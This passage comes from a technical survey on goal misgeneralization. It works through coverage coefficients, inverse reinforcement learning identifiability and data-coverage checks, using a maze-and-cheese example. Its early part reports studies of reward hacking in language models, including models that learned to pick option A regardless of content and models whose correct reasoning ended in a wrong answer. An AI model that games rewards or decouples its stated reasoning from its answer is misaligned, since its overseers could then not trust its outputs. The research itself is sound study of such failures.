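The effect persisted when 20% of the cued questions were counterexamples, a larger share than any of the maze tasks needed. If we count only cued questions and test only on maths, K is 5 at that point. But a useless search often does no harm, because the model can ignore the results and still answer correctly. In the maze theory's terms, L is small, so αL can stay below ε even at a large α. Each row comes from a single run of 30 training steps, so the apparent threshold between 20% and 30% is uncertain.

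Yang and colleagues also found different outcomes at the same ratio. With no counterexamples, a cue that resembled a web index raised searches on GSM8K by 39.2 points, but cues that suggested programming and were attached to the maths questions had little effect on the use of code for factual questions. The model had learned to use search well during training but had hardly improved at maths, and they suggest that a shortcut forms only for a tool the model has learned to use reliably. A penalty for unnecessary tool calls almost eliminated the extra searches, even though training still contained no cued maths questions and K was still infinite.

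In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) tested a closer counterpart to the coin at the end of the level. They trained ten language models on multiple-choice maths problems in which the correct answer was always option A. When they shuffled the options, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters chose A 94% of the time and got 31% right, whereas it got 82% right after training on shuffled options. The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems, even though K was infinite for all ten models.

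Some models still reached the correct solution in their reasoning but then selected a wrong option. Another model judged that Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters did this in about two thirds of its responses. This failure is similar to that of a mouse that navigates well but to the wrong place.

Mishra and colleagues then gave the models 200 more training steps with shuffled options. Some recovered almost completely, but two of the three runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 still chose A about 84% of the time on questions from other subjects, compared with 24% to 32% for models trained only on shuffled options. By then, the overall training mix included correct answers in every position, so K for the maths problems was finite even though the habit remained in those two runs.

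## When do the data tell two goals apart?

Suppose the mouse trains in mazes with grey walls and then runs in mazes with green ones. None of the deployment mazes appeared in training, so the environment ratio K is infinite, even if the cheese was placed throughout the training mazes and neither "go to the cheese" nor "go to the corner" depends on colour. A density ratio is affected by every novelty, whether or not it matters to any goal. A more useful measure would depend only on whether the new mazes separate goals that the old ones did not.

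### Coverage relative to a class of goals

Let r be the intended reward, and let 𝒢 be a class of candidate rewards that the agent might have learned to pursue instead. Define

C_𝒢 = max over g in 𝒢 of E_dep[(g − r)²] / E_train[(g − r)²],

where the averages run over samples of an environment, a state and an action, in deployment and in training, and 0/0 counts as 0. For each candidate, the ratio compares how much it disagrees with the intended reward in deployment and in training.

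If the class is finite, C_𝒢 is infinite exactly when some candidate matches the intended reward on all the training data but differs from it in deployment. The same holds for rewards that are linear in a finite list of features. (In other infinite classes, a series of candidates that come ever closer to a match can also make it infinite.)

The earlier example with four kinds of maze shows how C_𝒢 differs from K. K is infinite because the cheese was behind a door in 1% of deployment mazes but in none of the training mazes. For C_𝒢, each maze counts as one sample, with a disagreement of 1 if the two goals lead to different squares. If the only candidates are "cheese" and "corner", C_𝒢 is 0.50/0.051, or about 9.8, because the cheese was away from the corner in 50% of deployment mazes and 5.1% of training mazes. If the class also contains "cheese, unless it is behind a door", C_𝒢 is infinite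 too, because that goal matches the intended one in every training maze.

The coefficient limits regret in the same way as the earlier bound for a learned reward. If an agent optimizes g in deployment, its regret is at most 2√(C_𝒢 · E_train[(g − r)²]) / (1 − γ). This bound requires the ratio to be at most C_𝒢 both on the states that the best policy visits and on those that the agent's policy visits.

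C_𝒢 never exceeds the largest density ratio between deployment and training. It equals that ratio when the designer rules out no goals, because 𝒢 then contains every possible reward, including one that disagrees with r only on the worst-covered entry.

Theorists introduced ratios of this kind for value functions. *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) measures coverage by the largest ratio, over all functions in a class, of the squared Bellman error under a policy to the squared Bellman error in the data. With γ = 0, a function's Bellman error is its difference from the reward, and the coefficient becomes C_𝒢. Xie and colleagues point out that the coefficient can be small even for two very different distributions, if no function in the class distinguishes them. *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial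 Coverage* (Uehara and Sun, 2021) applies the same idea to models of the environment.

Xie and colleagues also give a bound for cases where the data leave a small part of a policy's visits uncovered. It splits the visits into a part with a limited coefficient and a remainder, which adds to the loss only to the extent that the functions still consistent with the data disagree there. The bound holds for the best such split, and the algorithm doesn't need to be given that split. In the maze example, the 1% of mazes with a door would add nothing to the loss if every goal still consistent with the training data led to the same behaviour there.

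### Two features

The coefficient is easy to calculate for rewards that are linear in two features, "cheese here" and "corner here". A candidate pays w₁ for being at the cheese and w₂ for being in the corner. The intended reward has weights (1, 0), and the proxy has weights (0, 1). Every candidate pays nothing on other squares, so we can leave those out and consider these samples:

| The mouse is | Share in training | Share in deployment |
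|---|---|---|
| At the cheese, in the corner | 1 − α | 0 |
| At the cheese, elsewhere | α/2 | 1/2 |
| In the corner, without cheese | α/2 | 1/2 |

The two goals agree in the first row and disagree by 1 in the last two. Their average squared disagreement is α in training and 1 in deployment, so the ratio is 1/α, or 50 when α = 2%. Even a complete change in the colour of the walls would not affect this ratio.

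No other choice of weights gives a larger ratio. To see this, write φ for the pair of features and Σ for the average of φφᵀ. If a candidate's weights differ from the intended ones by v, its average squared disagreement is vᵀΣv. In training and deployment, respectively, the matrices are

Σ_train = [ 1 − α/2, 1 − α ; 1 − α, 1 − α/2 ] and Σ_dep = [ 1/2, 0 ; 0, 1/2 ].

The training matrix has an eigenvalue of 2 − 3α/2 in the direction (1, 1) and one of α/2 in the direction (1, −1). With α = 2%, these are 1.97 and 0.01. The data therefore determine w₁ + w₂, the total reward for finding cheese in the corner, very well, but contain little information about how that total divides between the cheese and the corner. In deployment, both directions have an eigenvalue of 0.5, so the ratios of deployment to training eigenvalues are about 0.25 and 50.

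This is Jiang and Xie's linear coefficient for Bellman errors, applied to rewards. They also give a cruder upper bound on the coefficient that needs only the training data. It is the largest squared length of any feature vector divided by the smallest eigenvalue. Here the longest vector is (1, 1), for cheese in the corner, with squared length 2. The bound is therefore 2/0.01 = 200 instead of 50, but the designer doesn't have to forecast the deployment mazes. *What can online reinforcement learning with function approximation benefit from general coverage conditions?* (Liu, Viano and Cevher, 2023) lists a minimum on this eigenvalue as a separate coverage condition, called feature coverage.

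The smallest eigenvalue depends on how the designer writes down the features, though. Listing "corner here" six times adds no new reward functions and leaves the ratio at 50, but it makes five eigenvalues of the training matrix zero. The designer has to remove such redundant directions before using the smallest eigenvalue. Training can also turn out differently even when the ratio is unchanged. A network may learn some functions in a class more easily than others, as the extra dish grids in the maze experiments showed, and the coefficient doesn't reflect this.

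Jiang and Xie recommend an even smaller coefficient for estimating a policy's return. It squares the average error instead of averaging the squared errors, so the data need to cover only the policy's average features. Using it to tell goals apart would be a mistake, because two goals can give a policy the same return. In the deployment samples above, the mouse is at the cheese half the time and in the corner half the time, so its return is the same under "cheese" and "corner". Its average features point in the direction (1, 1), and the coefficient is only 0.25. This low value shows that the data are good enough to estimate the mouse's return, but not that they can tell the two goals apart.

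### Different rewards for the same goal

C_𝒢 can also be too strict, because two different rewards can lead to the same behaviour. For example, a candidate might give a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, plus a bonus of 1 at every step in any maze with green walls. It matches the intended reward in grey mazes and differs from it in every green one, so C_𝒢 is infinite. But if episodes have a fixed length, the mouse gets the same bonus whatever it does, and it still goes to the cheese.

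Coefficients for learning from preferences avoid this problem, because a comparison only provides information about the difference between two rewards. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines coverage relative to a class of rewards, a target policy and a reference policy. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) writes the definition out for language models. For each candidate g, let

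D = [r(x,y) − r(x,y′)] − [g(x,y) − g(x,y′)]

be the disagreement about how much better response y is than response y′ to the same prompt x. The coefficient is the largest value of

E[D] / √E_data[D²]

over the class, or 0 if that is negative. In the numerator, y comes from the target policy and y′ from the reference policy. Any bonus that depends only on the prompt cancels out. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) subtracts a baseline in the same way and notes that this leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

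In the mouse example, suppose each comparison is between a run to the cheese and a run to the corner in the same maze. If the cheese is away from the corner, the intended reward is 1 higher for the cheese run and the proxy reward is 1 higher for the corner run, so D is 2. Otherwise D is 0. If the cheese is away from the corner in a fraction α of the training comparisons and in every deployment maze, the coefficient is 2/√(4α) = 1/√α. At α = 2% this is about 7.1, and its square is 50, as before. If the target and reference policies are the same, the coefficient is 0.

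### What the designer has to know

A designer who uses C_𝒢 instead of K has to specify a class of candidate goals that contains the intended one. If the class omits it, the best-fitting candidate may be wrong even with perfect coverage. With linear features, the designer doesn't need to know which weights are intended, because the possible differences between candidates are the same whichever they are.

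The class must also contain the goal the agent learns, which is harder to ensure. In the experiment with the yellow line, a designer who listed only goals that refer to shape would have missed the mouse's preference for colour. The feature "green wall here" is zero in every training sample, so adding it to the two-feature example gives the training matrix an eigenvalue of zero and makes the coefficient infinite. Leaving it out assumes that green walls don't matter to the agent, which we can't confirm from the training data.

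A larger class protects against more proxies and depends less on the designer's judgement, but it gives a less encouraging coefficient, closer to the density ratio.

### Identifying a goal from behaviour

Results in inverse reinforcement learning, a separate line of research, seem to require much less diversity. In this setting, an observer sees an agent's behavior but not its rewards, and tries to infer the reward that the agent is maximizing. Some of the results require only two environments, and none of the main ones involves a density ratio.

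In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) separate two reasons why an observer can't determine a reward. Some rewards, such as r and 2r + 3, lead to the same behaviour in every environment, so the difference between them doesn't matter. Other rewards lead to the same behaviour only in the environments seen so far. In their example, an agent in a grid always takes the shortest path to square x. It may value only x, or it may also value another square, y, but less. In a maze with different walls, the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, which shows that y has value and roughly how much.

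If the observer can design any environment at all, a number proportional to log(d/ε) is enough to find the reward of each of d states to within ε, on a scale where the worst state has 0 and the best has 1. The procedure has two stages:

1. Pair up the states and let the agent choose between the two in each pair. One environment can contain all the pairs, so each round halves the number of candidates for the best state. A similar tournament finds the worst.
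2. In every remaining state, offer a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states. Adjust the odds by binary search until the agent is indifferent.

For 100 states and an accuracy of 0.01, this takes about 21 environments, with seven for each of the two tournaments and seven for the binary search. So few are enough because the observer sees what the agent would do in every state, and every choice is exactly optimal.

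When the observer can only move walls, Amin and Singh pick each new maze so that even the least informative response rules out as many candidate rewards as possible. In a 10-by-10 grid with one reward of 10 and five rewards of 1, the largest error in any square averaged more than 5 for the best single-maze method they found.

### What a second environment adds

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, explain why one environment is not enough. They assume that the agent maximizes reward plus λ times the entropy of its action probabilities. Such an agent takes every action sometimes, and better actions more often, so its policy π also reveals how strong its preferences are. Even so, for any function v of the state, the reward

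λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

leads to exactly the same policy. The last two terms pay the agent v(s) for leaving a state and charge it γ times the value of v in the next state. Over a whole run, these payments add up to v at the starting state, whatever route the agent takes. In a maze with 49 positions, that leaves 49 numbers that the observer can't determine.

The terms in v cancel only if the amount subtracted matches the state the agent actually reaches. If the same move leads somewhere else in a new environment, these terms can change the agent's behaviour. This is why a reward inferred in one environment may fail in another, and why a second environment helps identify the reward. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments identify it up to a constant if no non-constant choice of v is compatible with both. Two different discount factors can have the same effect.

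Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turn this into a computable test in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The observer stacks the two environments' transition matrices into one matrix, which must have rank 2S − 1, where S is the number of states. The condition is easy to satisfy. All 100 randomly generated cases with 18 states passed, as did two versions of a grid in which moves went astray 40% and 20% of the time.

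The condition always fails if part of the state changes independently of the agent, as the wind does in one of their grids. The layout of a maze is also such a variable if we count it as part of the state. In that case, no number of environments can identify the reward completely, because a bonus that depends only on the layout never affects behaviour. This ambiguity is harmless, as it was with the bonus for green walls.

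Rolland and colleagues therefore give a weaker condition for generalizing without full identification. If watching the agent in a third environment would not rule out any more rewards, then every reward that fits the first two leads to an optimal policy in the third. In the windy grid, four environments with different winds were enough to train an optimal agent for other winds. Restricting the class of rewards can also help. In a model of a firm's investments, the matrix had a rank of 552, short of the required 799. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features, the corresponding condition held and they recovered the reward exactly.

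### Nearly identical environments

These conditions only test whether environments differ structurally. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows why that is not enough when the observer has only a sample of the agent's behaviour. In the paper's example, an agent gets a reward of 1 in state 1 and nothing in state 0. In the first environment, its actions have no effect. In the second, one action in state 0 raises the probability of staying there by a small amount β. The rank condition holds for any positive β.

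When β is small, however, the agent acts almost at random in both environments. Its behaviour then fits the opposite reward, −1 for being in state 1, almost as well as the true reward does. If an observer infers this opposite reward and uses it to choose a policy for a third environment where actions do matter, that policy loses about 4.8, on a scale where a reward of 1 at every step has a value of 10.

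They replace the rank condition with an angle θ between the two sets of reward changes that the environments can't detect. Apart from the constant function, which neither can detect, these sets should be as different as possible. If the agent's behaviour in both environments is within ε̂ of optimal for the inferred reward, the loss in any other environment is at most a constant times

ε̂ / sin²(θ/2).

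The factor 1/sin²(θ/2) is 2 when θ is 90 degrees, about 130 at 10 degrees and about 13,000 at 1 degree. Like a coverage coefficient, it converts an error in the observed environments into an error elsewhere. The constant can be very large, because with the usual entropy term it grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ). In a grid with wind from two directions, stronger wind increased θ, and the inferred rewards transferred better to new conditions.

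### Structure and probability mass

With a finite number of demonstrations, it also matters how many come from each environment. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give guarantees that include both factors. They assume a reward that is linear in known features and an expert who is optimal apart from a known amount of randomness. Each environment P has an information matrix H_P, which measures how strongly the expert's behaviour there responds to a change in the reward weights. After enough demonstrations in environments P₁ to P_n, the loss in environment P is at most a statistical error term times

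max over v of vᵀH_P v / vᵀ(H_P₁ + … + H_P_n)v.

This has the same form as the ratio in the two-feature example. Suppose only one kind of maze gives information about how the reward divides between the cheese and the corner, and a share α of the n demonstrations come from it. Together they provide αn times the information that one of them does, so the ratio for such mazes is at least 1/(αn). If all the demonstrations came from these mazes, the ratio could be as low as 1/n. Their rarity therefore raises the ratio by a factor of up to 1/α, or 50 at α = 2%, as it did for rewards.

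The data can thus separate two goals only if the training environments differ structurally, and the amount of data needed depends on how probable the distinguishing environments are. A single maze with the cheese away from the corner is enough for an observer who knows exactly what an optimal mouse would do there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' mice, which learned from imperfect training, needed about 10% of their mazes to be of this kind. For such learners, counting structurally different environments is too optimistic, and a ratio that weights each difference by its frequency is a better measure.

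Villin and colleagues also ran an experiment that separates the two factors. They generated sets of ten environments with 20 states each and collected 100 demonstrations. The environments in an evenly diverse set all differ from each other about equally, while an unevenly diverse set has some that are similar and others that are isolated. The table gives the worst loss, multiplied by 100, in 1,000 new environments.

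| Source of the demonstrations | Evenly diverse set | Unevenly diverse set |
|---|---|---|
| One environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| The most informative environment each time | 2.86 | 12.63 |

Using several environments made a large difference in the evenly diverse sets, and the choice among them hardly mattered. In the unevenly diverse sets, using each environment in turn helped only a little, but concentrating on the informative ones reduced the loss by a further third. The expert was simulated and the environments were small, so these figures don't show how large either effect would be in a realistic task.

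If none of the available environments reveals a reward direction, more demonstrations don't help to identify it. The bound for a new environment therefore has a second term that doesn't shrink with more data. This term depends on how much behaviour in the new environment responds to the unrevealed directions. The situation corresponds to an infinite C_𝒢, except that the loss stays finite because the reward weights are bounded.

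Other recent results with finite data either need some form of coverage or recover less than the true reward. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, combine data from several imperfect demonstrators whose degree of suboptimality is known. Each demonstrator's data rule out some rewards, and one of the paper's guarantees holds without a near-optimal demonstrator if the data have sufficient coverage. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) bounds the error in estimating one particular reward among those that fit the behaviour, which may not be the agent's actual reward. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that in a single environment, the reward also remains undetermined wherever the optimal policy never goes.

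How informative an environment is depends on who is learning. In another experiment, with 100 random mazes, Villin and colleagues' method needed 20 demonstrations to match the loss that taking each maze in turn reached with 100. The method often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An expert who can't reach any goal wanders at random, so the observer can infer that all the squares within reach are worth the same, whereas such a maze is useless to an agent that trains on rewards.

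## How much coverage can a designer achieve and check?

The best coverage a designer can achieve depends on how much deployment environments might vary. If they vary in ten yes-or-no respects and any combination may occur, no training distribution brings the environment ratio K below 1,024. If at most one of the ten departs from a known base setting, the lowest achievable K is 11. Checking coverage is harder, because the coefficients depend on an optimal policy and a deployment distribution that the designer doesn't know.

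### The smallest possible coefficient

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, define coverability as the smallest coefficient that any data distribution could achieve for a class of policies:

C_cov = min over μ: max over π, s and a of d^π(s,a) / μ(s,a).

They calculate it for each time step and take the largest value, but the argument is the same for a single occupancy measure. Let m(s,a) be the highest probability that any policy in the class gives to action a in state s, and let M be the sum of m(s,a) over all states and actions. Then C_cov = M, and the proof has two steps:

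1. No distribution does better than M. If μ has a coefficient of C, then m(s,a) ≤ C μ(s,a) for every state and action. Adding these inequalities gives M ≤ C, because μ sums to 1.
2. One distribution achieves M. Let μ(s,a) = m(s,a)/M. For any policy, the ratio is then M d^π(s,a)/m(s,a), which is at most M because d^π(s,a) never exceeds m(s,a).

For the optimal policy and the badly covered policy in the earlier table, the highest probabilities on the four entries are 0.80, 0.20, 0 and 0.90, so the pair's coverability is the sum, 1.90. The best data distribution gives the entries shares of 42%, 11%, 0 and 47%. The data in the table had a coefficient of 90, so nearly all of that came from the choice of data rather than the policies.

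Coverability is low when policies overlap. In the earlier branching episode with a million separate paths, the sum is about a million. For a single policy, the sum is always 1 because the policy's own occupancy measure covers it perfectly, but this doesn't help a designer who doesn't yet know the policy.

An agent that explores can benefit from low coverability without knowing the best distribution. Xie and colleagues analyse an existing algorithm, GOLF, which keeps every value function that fits its data so far and follows the most optimistic one. If the function class is Bellman complete, the total return it loses over T episodes of H steps is at most of the order of H√(C_cov T log|F|), ignoring smaller logarithms. The bound on the average loss per episode halves when the number of episodes quadruples. The agent can be badly wrong about a state and action only until it has visited them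 often enough. For each of the H time steps, these early visits add at most 2C_cov to the total loss.

A good data distribution can also exist without anyone being able to find it. Xie and colleagues give an example with a branching episode in which one final action pays a reward. Data that follow the path to the reward reveal an error in every wrong value function in the class, so coverage relative to that class is good. An agent that doesn't know the path still needs a number of episodes exponential in H. A designer who doesn't know the proxy has a similar problem choosing the most informative mazes.

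### The best training distribution for an uncertain deployment

The proof doesn't depend on the distributions coming from policies, so it also applies to environments. Let 𝒫 be the set of deployment distributions that the designer considers possible. The smallest achievable environment ratio is

K = Σ_c max over p in 𝒫 of p(c),

and the best training distribution gives each environment a share proportional to its highest possible deployment probability. Suppose the cheese will be at the right end of the corridor in somewhere between 10% and 50% of deployment episodes. The highest probabilities are 0.9 for the left end and 0.5 for the right, so K is 1.4, and the designer should put the cheese at the right end in 0.5/1.4, or 36%, of training episodes.

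With ten binary factors, such as the position of the cheese, the colour of the walls and the presence of a door, there are 1,024 kinds of maze. The achievable ratio depends on what the designer can rule out:

| What the designer knows about deployment | Smallest achievable K |
|---|---|
| Nothing: any mix of the 1,024 kinds is possible | 1,024 |
| At most three factors depart from the base setting | 176 |
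| At most two factors depart | 56 |
| At most one factor departs | 11 |
| Each factor departs independently, with an unknown probability of up to 10% | 2.6 |
| The exact distribution | 1 |

In the first row, deployment might consist entirely of any one kind of maze, so the highest possible probability of each kind is 1. If at most one factor can depart from the base setting, only that setting and ten variations remain. In the row with independent factors, a maze with k departures has a probability of at most 0.1^k, and these limits add up to 1.1^10.

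Deployment regret is at most K times the training regret. To guarantee a deployment regret below 0.1, a designer must get training regret down to about 0.0001 when K is 1,024, but only to 0.009 when K is 11. A designer who can't forecast deployment can still lower K by restricting where the agent is used.

A larger K doesn't always mean weaker protection against a given proxy, though. An even mix of all 1,024 kinds makes "go to the corner" much easier to exclude than an even mix of the 11 kinds, because the cheese is away from the corner half the time instead of one time in 11. The wider mix has a K of 1,024 because K also covers a much stranger proxy, one that fails in only one combination of all ten settings. If the designer assumes that any proxy's failures depend on at most two of the factors, each proxy fails in at least a quarter of the wider mix, so coverage relative to that class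 of goals is at worst 4. But the calculation doesn't show that a network will learn only such simple proxies.

### Images and irrelevant noise

As mentioned earlier, coverage can be good even if an agent never sees the same image twice, as long as the images come from a few hidden states. Xie and colleagues' proof shows why. Suppose state s produces image x with probability q(x|s), and no two states can produce the same image. Take a good data distribution μ over states, and let each state produce its images in the usual way. The ratio for an image is then

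q(x|s) d^π(s,a) / [ q(x|s) μ(s,a) ] = d^π(s,a) / μ(s,a),

so the images make no difference.

Coverability also doesn't increase when the state includes something that changes independently of the agent, such as the weather, even if the policy reacts to it. A mouse that goes left in sunshine and right in rain links its position to the weather, but the probability of being on a given square in sunshine still can't exceed the probability of sunshine times the highest probability of being on that square under any policy. If the data have the same mix of weather, the probability of sunshine cancels in the coverage ratio.

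Neither result covers a change in appearance between training and deployment, because the cancellation requires q to be the same in both. If green walls appear in 1% of training mazes and half of deployment mazes, the ratio for images with green walls is 50 times as large. Irrelevant variation is harmless only while its distribution stays the same. In the ten-factor example, wall colour doubles K if deployment could have any mix of colours, but it doesn't increase K if colour is independent of the other factors and the designer knows how often each colour will occur and reproduces those frequencies in training.

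### How many environments to draw

Even a well-chosen distribution produces only a finite number of training environments. If 1% of mazes distinguish two goals, 300 independent draws include three of them on average. They include none with a probability of 0.99^300, or about 5%, and at most one about 20% of the time. More ambitious aims need surprisingly few additional draws:

| Aim, with 95% confidence | Mazes needed |
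|---|---|
| Include a maze that exposes one particular proxy | 300 |
| Include a maze for each of ten proxies, each exposed by a different 1% of mazes | 530 |
| Expose every policy, out of a million, that fails in at least 1% of mazes | 1,700 |

The numbers grow slowly because each extra draw lowers the chance of missing any given proxy by the same proportion. For the last row, a policy that fails in at least 1% of mazes has at most a 0.99^n chance of passing n draws, and multiplying by a million bounds the chance that any such policy in the class passes. But the table assumes that training eliminates every policy that fails in at least one sampled maze. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' corner task, even thousands of distinguishing mazes were not enough.

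A designer who controls the generator can also cover all 1,024 kinds of maze with 1,024 mazes by generating each kind once. Random sampling would need about 7,700 mazes on average to include every kind.

*Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* gives a bound that doesn't require perfect performance in the sample. It has one term for the number of environments and one for coverage within them. The environment term accounts for the chance that a policy does better in the sampled environments than it does on average. For a million policies and returns between 0 and 1, a standard calculation shows that about 3,500 environments are enough to bring every policy's sample average within 0.05 of its true average, with 95% confidence. The policy that does best in the sample then has a true average at most 0.1 below that of the best policy. The paper's own constants are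 looser and give about 180,000 environments for the same loss.

A guarantee of 0.1 can't exclude a proxy that does harm in only 1% of environments, because its average loss is at most 0.01. Tightening the guarantee to 0.01 takes 100 times as many environments, or 350,000 by the standard calculation. The table's much lower figure of 1,700 applies only to a policy that is perfect in every sampled maze.

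The coverage term averages the learner's uncertainty along the best policy's path in each environment. For environments with linear features, the paper uses a constant c_i to measure how evenly the data cover environment i, where 1 is the best possible value. The term is proportional to 1/√m times the average of 1/√c_i, where m is the number of trajectories per environment. If c_i is 1 in 99 environments and 0.0001 in the hundredth, the average of 1/√c_i is 1.99 instead of 1, so one poorly covered environment nearly doubles the term.

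The bound also suggests how to divide a fixed number of trajectories among environments. If both terms had the same constant, the best use of 10,000 trajectories would be 100 environments with 100 trajectories each. With more environments, each would have too few trajectories, because the algorithm evaluates every environment separately. A method that shares information between environments could do better with more environments.

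Wang (2025) reports in *Towards More Efficient, Robust, Instance-adaptive, and Generalizable Sequential Decision Making* that these methods considerably outperformed earlier offline methods on Procgen, a collection of generated games that includes CoinRun. Better scores are evidence that the algorithms work, but they don't show that the two terms of the bound can predict how well an agent will generalize.

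### Merged data without labels

Many datasets don't record which environment each step came from. *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* proves that a learner can't distinguish such a merged dataset from data collected in a single "average" environment. The proof assumes that the learner's policy depends only on the current state, which doesn't reveal the environment. In the paper's counterexample, two environments are equally likely and the agent makes one choice among three actions. These rewards reproduce its result:

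| Action | Reward in environment 1 | Reward in environment 2 | Where the data include it | Average in the data | True average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1 | −1 | Environment 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Middle | 0 | 1 | Environment 1, rarely | 0 | 0.5 |
| Down | −1 | 1 | Environment 2 | 1 | 0 |

The people or programs that collected the data chose well in each environment, so up and down appear only where they give a reward of 1. A learner without labels estimates that both always give 1 and that the middle action gives 0. Even with more data of the same kind, it chooses up or down and has an expected return of 0, when the middle action would give 0.5.

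As in the corridor example, the coefficient shows the gap only if it includes the environment. For the policy that always goes up, the coefficient is about 2 in the merged data and infinite when the environment is included.

But labels alone wouldn't solve this problem. They would show that nobody had tried up in environment 2, but a learner could learn the value of the middle action only from records of that action being taken there. The paper suggests that missing labels may explain why imitation sometimes generalizes better than offline reinforcement learning. In this example, though, imitation does no better, because copying the data means going up half the time and down half the time, for an average return of 0.

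### Estimating coverage from data

Steier notes that nobody can compute C* exactly, because it depends on the unknown optimal policy. A designer can instead estimate coverage for a candidate policy, and Steier recommends several measures.

A designer can estimate density ratios by training a classifier to tell recorded steps from steps that the candidate policy takes in a learned model of the environment. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of both, a step it gives a 90% chance of coming from the policy has an estimated ratio of 0.9/0.1 = 9. Steier caps very large ratios because they make later calculations unstable.

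**Effective sample size.** If w_i is the estimated ratio for record i, the effective sample size is

(Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i².

This is roughly how many records from the candidate policy itself would be equally informative. For 10,000 records distributed as in the four-entry table, it is about 9,000 for the optimal policy and 120 for the badly covered one.

**Leverage scores.** Let x be the list of features for one record, and let X be the matrix of features for all records. The leverage score is

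xᵀ (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ x,

where λ is a small constant. The score is close to 1 if no other record resembles this one, and close to 1/n if n records share the same features. Take 1,000 samples from the two-feature example in which "cheese" and "corner" disagree 2% of the time. The score is about 0.001 for cheese in the corner and 0.05 for cheese elsewhere. This fiftyfold difference is close to the coefficient of 50 found for that example. A designer can calculate the score for a planned deployment maze without knowing any rewards, but only for features that are on the list.

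Steier's test accepts a dataset if the effective sample size is at least 200, the 99th percentile of the ratios is at most 30, and the 95th percentile of the leverage scores is at most 0.5. These limits are practical defaults and do not follow from a theorem. In a worked example with a 10-by-10 grid, 5,000 episodes of random behaviour give an effective sample size of 74 and a 99th-percentile ratio of 115, so the test rejects them. The designer then collects 200 more episodes, using the candidate policy with some random moves. The effective sample size rises to 312, the 99th-percentile ratio falls to 21, and the data pass.

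A few extra episodes can make such a difference because a policy's coefficient can't exceed 1/ρ if a share ρ of the data comes from that policy. Here ρ is about 3.8%, which would limit the coefficient to 26 if the extra episodes followed the policy exactly. The same bound applies to environments. If 2% of training mazes come from the actual deployment distribution, K is at most 50, even if the designer knows nothing else about that distribution.

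### What these measures can miss

All three measures can look good when the data lack the most important steps. Suppose a policy spends 10% of its time on one entry that makes up 70% of the data and 90% on another that the data don't contain. Its true coefficient is infinite. But the ratio is 0.14 on the first entry and 0 on all the other recorded ones, so for 10,000 records the effective sample size is 7,000. The leverage scores of the recorded steps don't reveal the gap, but averaging the ratios over the data does. Accurate ratios average 1 if the data cover everything the policy does, and here they average 0.1. Steier's three limits don't include this check.

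Even that check depends on the learned model. If every training maze had the cheese in the corner, a model learned from those mazes may never generate one with the cheese elsewhere, and the estimated ratios would all be close to 1. A corner-seeking mouse would pass the check, because the training data cover its behaviour well.

Percentiles can also miss the few samples that separate the goals. In the two-feature example, these are only 2% of the samples, so the 95th percentile of the leverage scores is 0.001 whether or not they are enough to tell the goals apart. The highest scores are therefore more useful for detecting proxy goals.

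The estimates also have errors. Steier lists confidence intervals for the estimates as an open problem when the learner uses function approximation, mainly because density ratios are hard to estimate in high dimensions. Steier recommends fitting the classifier on one part of the data and calculating the ratios on another, since calculating them on the classifier's training data makes coverage look better than it is.

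A designer can check coverage more directly with a sample of real deployment environments. Suppose the designer sorts mazes into kinds and calls a kind rare if it makes up less than 1% of training. Every other kind makes up at least 1% of training, so its deployment share can't be more than 100 times its training share. If 300 mazes drawn at random from deployment include no rare kinds, the designer can be 95% confident that rare kinds make up no more than 1% of deployment. By the earlier bound for partly covered environments, deployment regret is then at most 100 times the training regret plus 0.01, for returns between 0 and 1. The bound holds only if mazes of the same kind are alike in training and deployment, which depends on how the designer defines the kinds.

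### Does better coverage predict better generalization?

The best direct evidence concerns the number of training tasks, a cruder measure than any of these coefficients. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hidaoui, Ebead and colleagues (2026) trained teams of agents on recorded data from four simulated settings, including a robot warehouse, and tested them on tasks that were not in the training data. Each setting had between 5 and 10 training tasks, which differed in features such as the layout and the number of agents.

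Training on several tasks instead of one multiplied the average test score by 5.4 in the warehouse, 3.2 in a combat game, 2.9 in a game called Connector and 1.3 in a foraging game. Adding tasks also adds data, so Hidaoui and colleagues separately increased the number of recorded steps for a fixed set of warehouse tasks. Scores on the training tasks rose, but scores on new tasks levelled off. This fits the zero-shot bound, where more recorded steps from the same environments don't reduce the environment term.

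The agents received no task labels, but they could infer the task from their observations, which may be why merging the data did no harm. The gains from adding tasks levelled off after a certain number, which the researchers attribute to the size of the network, and one algorithm got worse in the foraging game as tasks were added. None of the test tasks appeared in training, so K was infinite in every case and couldn't have predicted these differences. The scores also don't show whether a team that failed was incompetent or had learned the wrong goal.

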